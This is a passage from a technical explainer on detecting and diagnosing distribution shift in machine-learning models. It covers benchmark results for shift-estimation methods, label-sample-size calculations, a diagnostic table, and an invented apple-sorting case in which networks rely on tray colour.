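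The error of the resulting estimate is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the reweighted old inputs and the new inputs, measured by how often pairs of models disagree on each. Matching the right statistics makes this term small. The second is the combined error of the best single model on both datasets, which becomes large if their labels conflict. As in Ben-David and colleagues' result, we can't tell from unlabeled data how large the second term is. The weights depend only on the inputs, so the reweighted data keep the old label probabilities for each input, even if those probabilities have changed.

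Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on 292 artificial covariate shifts, on joint shifts that also changed the class proportions, and on natural shifts in income data between US states and years. They measured a model's error as the distance between its predicted probability and the true label, so predicting 70% for the correct class counts as an error of 0.3. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error for some of the larger shifts.

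| Method | Covariate shifts that raised error by 0.11–0.21 | Joint shifts that raised error by 0.27–0.34 | Natural shifts that raised error by 0.24–0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic projection alignment | 0.009 | 0.064 | 0.055 |
| SEES, continuous version | 0.017 | 0.222 | 0.186 |
| SEES, discrete version | 0.044 | 0.235 | 0.163 |
| Domain-classifier weights | 0.026 | 0.249 | 0.167 |

On the joint shifts, the other three methods missed most of the increase in error. Assuming that nothing had changed would have given errors of 0.27 to 0.34, which is not much worse. Chen and colleagues reported small errors for SEES. The difference may come from the size of the shifts, since they averaged over all pairs of states or years, and from their different measure of error.

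Entropic projection alignment detected 76.5% of the harmful covariate shifts and raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the harmless ones. Weighting by a domain classifier detected almost as many, 75.7%, but its false alarm rate was 17.1%. The study reports no false alarms on joint and natural shifts, but none were possible because all of those shifts increased the error. Amoukou and colleagues tested only tabular data and created their joint shifts by resampling real records, so their results don't show what happens when annotators change their conventions.

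### Attributing a measured drop

With labels from both datasets, a developer can test for concept shift more directly. DISDE divides the average drop, which can hide a serious problem in one group. If accuracy falls by 20 points for a tenth of patients and doesn't change for the rest, the overall drop is only 2 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* introduces SHIFT, which tests whether changed inputs or changed outcomes have caused an unacceptable drop in any sufficiently large subgroup. The user sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum drop.

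If SHIFT finds such a subgroup, it tests whether a change in only a few variables could explain the drop. It keeps each explanation unless the test rejects it. With few labels, the test may be too weak to reject many explanations, so a flagged variable is a candidate for further checks and not an established cause.

*A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk Model* (2026) checks whether a drop in a credit-scoring model's performance comes from a changed mix of borrowers, then whether it comes from covariate shift, and attributes any remaining drop to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. But the remainder also includes whatever the earlier steps failed to capture, such as the effect of new kinds of borrower with no close match in the old data.

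*TRACE* (2026) examines why a retrained model does better or worse on the original population. It divides the change in performance into the effects of covariate shift, instability in retraining and imperfect generalization on each dataset. It assumes pure covariate shift, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

A developer may not yet have inputs from the new setting. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) tried to predict performance drops from in-distribution results alone, for detectors of jamming and other interference with satellite navigation. Features such as the overlap between the two classes' scores predicted the drop for unseen detectors with an R² of 0.47 in simulation, but only 0.11 on the larger of two real datasets that allowed the full test. On that dataset, predictions for an unseen type of attack were worse than guessing the average drop. In-distribution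 results may therefore help identify fragile models, but they can't replace data from the new setting.

### What a few new labels buy

To compare two models, the developer can score both on the same labeled examples. If exactly one of them is right on a share *q* of examples and their accuracies differ by δ, the standard error of the difference with *n* labels is

√((*q* − δ²)/*n*).

If two models differ in correctness on 15% of examples and by 5 points in accuracy, 300 labels give a standard error of 2.2 points on the accuracy gap and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. The standard error is 3.8 points with 100 labels and 1.2 with 1,000. With 300 labels, the better model would score higher about 99% of the time, but the difference would be statistically significant only about 62% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 460 labels.

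Labeling only the inputs on which the models disagree is more efficient. Suppose they give different answers on 20% of the new inputs. One model is right on half of these, the other on a quarter, and neither on the rest, so their overall accuracies again differ by 5 points. Labeling 300 randomly chosen disagreements estimates this difference with a standard error of only 1.0 point. However, we can't estimate either model's overall accuracy from these labels, because they exclude the inputs on which the models agree.

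A random sample of all new inputs is more useful for diagnosis. The same 300 labels can be used to score every candidate model, estimate the new class proportions and check whether accuracy fell within each class. They also reveal concept shifts that can't be detected from unlabeled data. The sample must be random because labels that arrive early may be unrepresentative. For instance, loans that have already defaulted provide little information about borrowers who are still paying.

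The table gives a next step for common observations, most of which fit several kinds of shift.

| Observation | Kinds of shift that fit | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| A domain classifier can't separate old from new inputs | None, or concept shift | Label a random sample of new inputs |
| A domain classifier separates them easily | Any kind except a pure concept shift | Find the features it uses, change them in old examples and see whether the models' predictions change |
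| Models predict one class much more often than before | Label-proportion shift, covariate shift, cue reversal or cue removal | Estimate the class proportions with several models |
| Those estimates agree | Label-proportion shift, or a change that misleads all the models alike | Reweight the class accuracies, then label a small sample |
| Those estimates conflict | Covariate shift, cue reversal or cue removal, possibly with changed proportions | Test suspected cues on old examples |
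| Agreement between networks has a weak trend | Cue reversal, cue removal or a large covariate shift | Rule out noise and mixed model families, then label a sample |
| Agreement has a strong trend | Mild covariate shift, label-proportion shift, concept shift, or reversal of a cue all the networks share | Label a sample and compare accuracy with the agreement line |
| Accuracy is far below the agreement line | Concept shift, or reversal of a shared cue | Have the same people relabel old and new examples, then compare outcomes for matching inputs |
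| Accuracy falls mainly where a cue conflicts with the label | Cue reversal or cue removal | Plot the trend on conflicting examples |

### An invented case, from suspicion to decision

In this invented example, a fruit company has 20 neural networks that sort photographs of apples into "sound" and "damaged". It trained and tested them at its old plant, where 40% of the apples were damaged. Network A has the highest in-distribution accuracy, 92.5%, and network B has 90.5%. The company plans to use A at a new plant.

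In a trial without labels, A classifies 69% of the new plant's apples as damaged, up from 42% at the old one. The new plant's apples may be worse, but the photographs may also have changed. Black-box shift estimation puts the damaged share at 72% using A and 54% using B. This difference is far larger than the sampling error, so a change in class proportions can't fully explain the shift.

A domain classifier correctly identifies which plant a photograph comes from 85% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the company masks everything except the apple. The main difference is the tray. The old plant used blue trays mostly for apples picked up from the ground, 80% of which were damaged, and white trays for the rest. The new plant uses blue trays for every apple.

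The company can test this cue with its old labeled photographs. On sound apples in blue trays, A is right only 50% of the time and B 75%, so A apparently relies more on the tray. The agreement trend across all 20 networks has an R² of only 0.6 on the new photographs, which suggests that the networks differ in how much they rely on the tray. A and B disagree on 21% of the new photographs, so choosing the wrong one could lower accuracy by up to 21 percentage points.

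That is enough to justify paying for labels. Inspectors label 300 random photographs from the new plant, mixed with 150 from the old one, without knowing which plant each came from. Their labels match 96% of the existing labels on the old photographs, so they seem to be applying the old convention. They find that 40% of the new apples are damaged, the same share as before.

On the 300 new photographs, A is right on 208 (69%) and B on 247 (82%), a difference of 13 points with a standard error of 2.5. Finally, the company takes each network's old accuracies on sound and damaged apples in blue trays and weights them by the new class proportions. This gives 69% for A and 82% for B, which matches the new results, so there is no sign of a further problem.

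The company uses B instead of A for now, with inspectors rechecking every apple that B classifies as damaged, and retrains all 20 networks on photographs with the tray masked. It will choose the retrained network with the highest accuracy on the 300 labeled photographs from the new plant, then label another 300 to measure its accuracy, because the best of 20 scores is probably partly due to luck.
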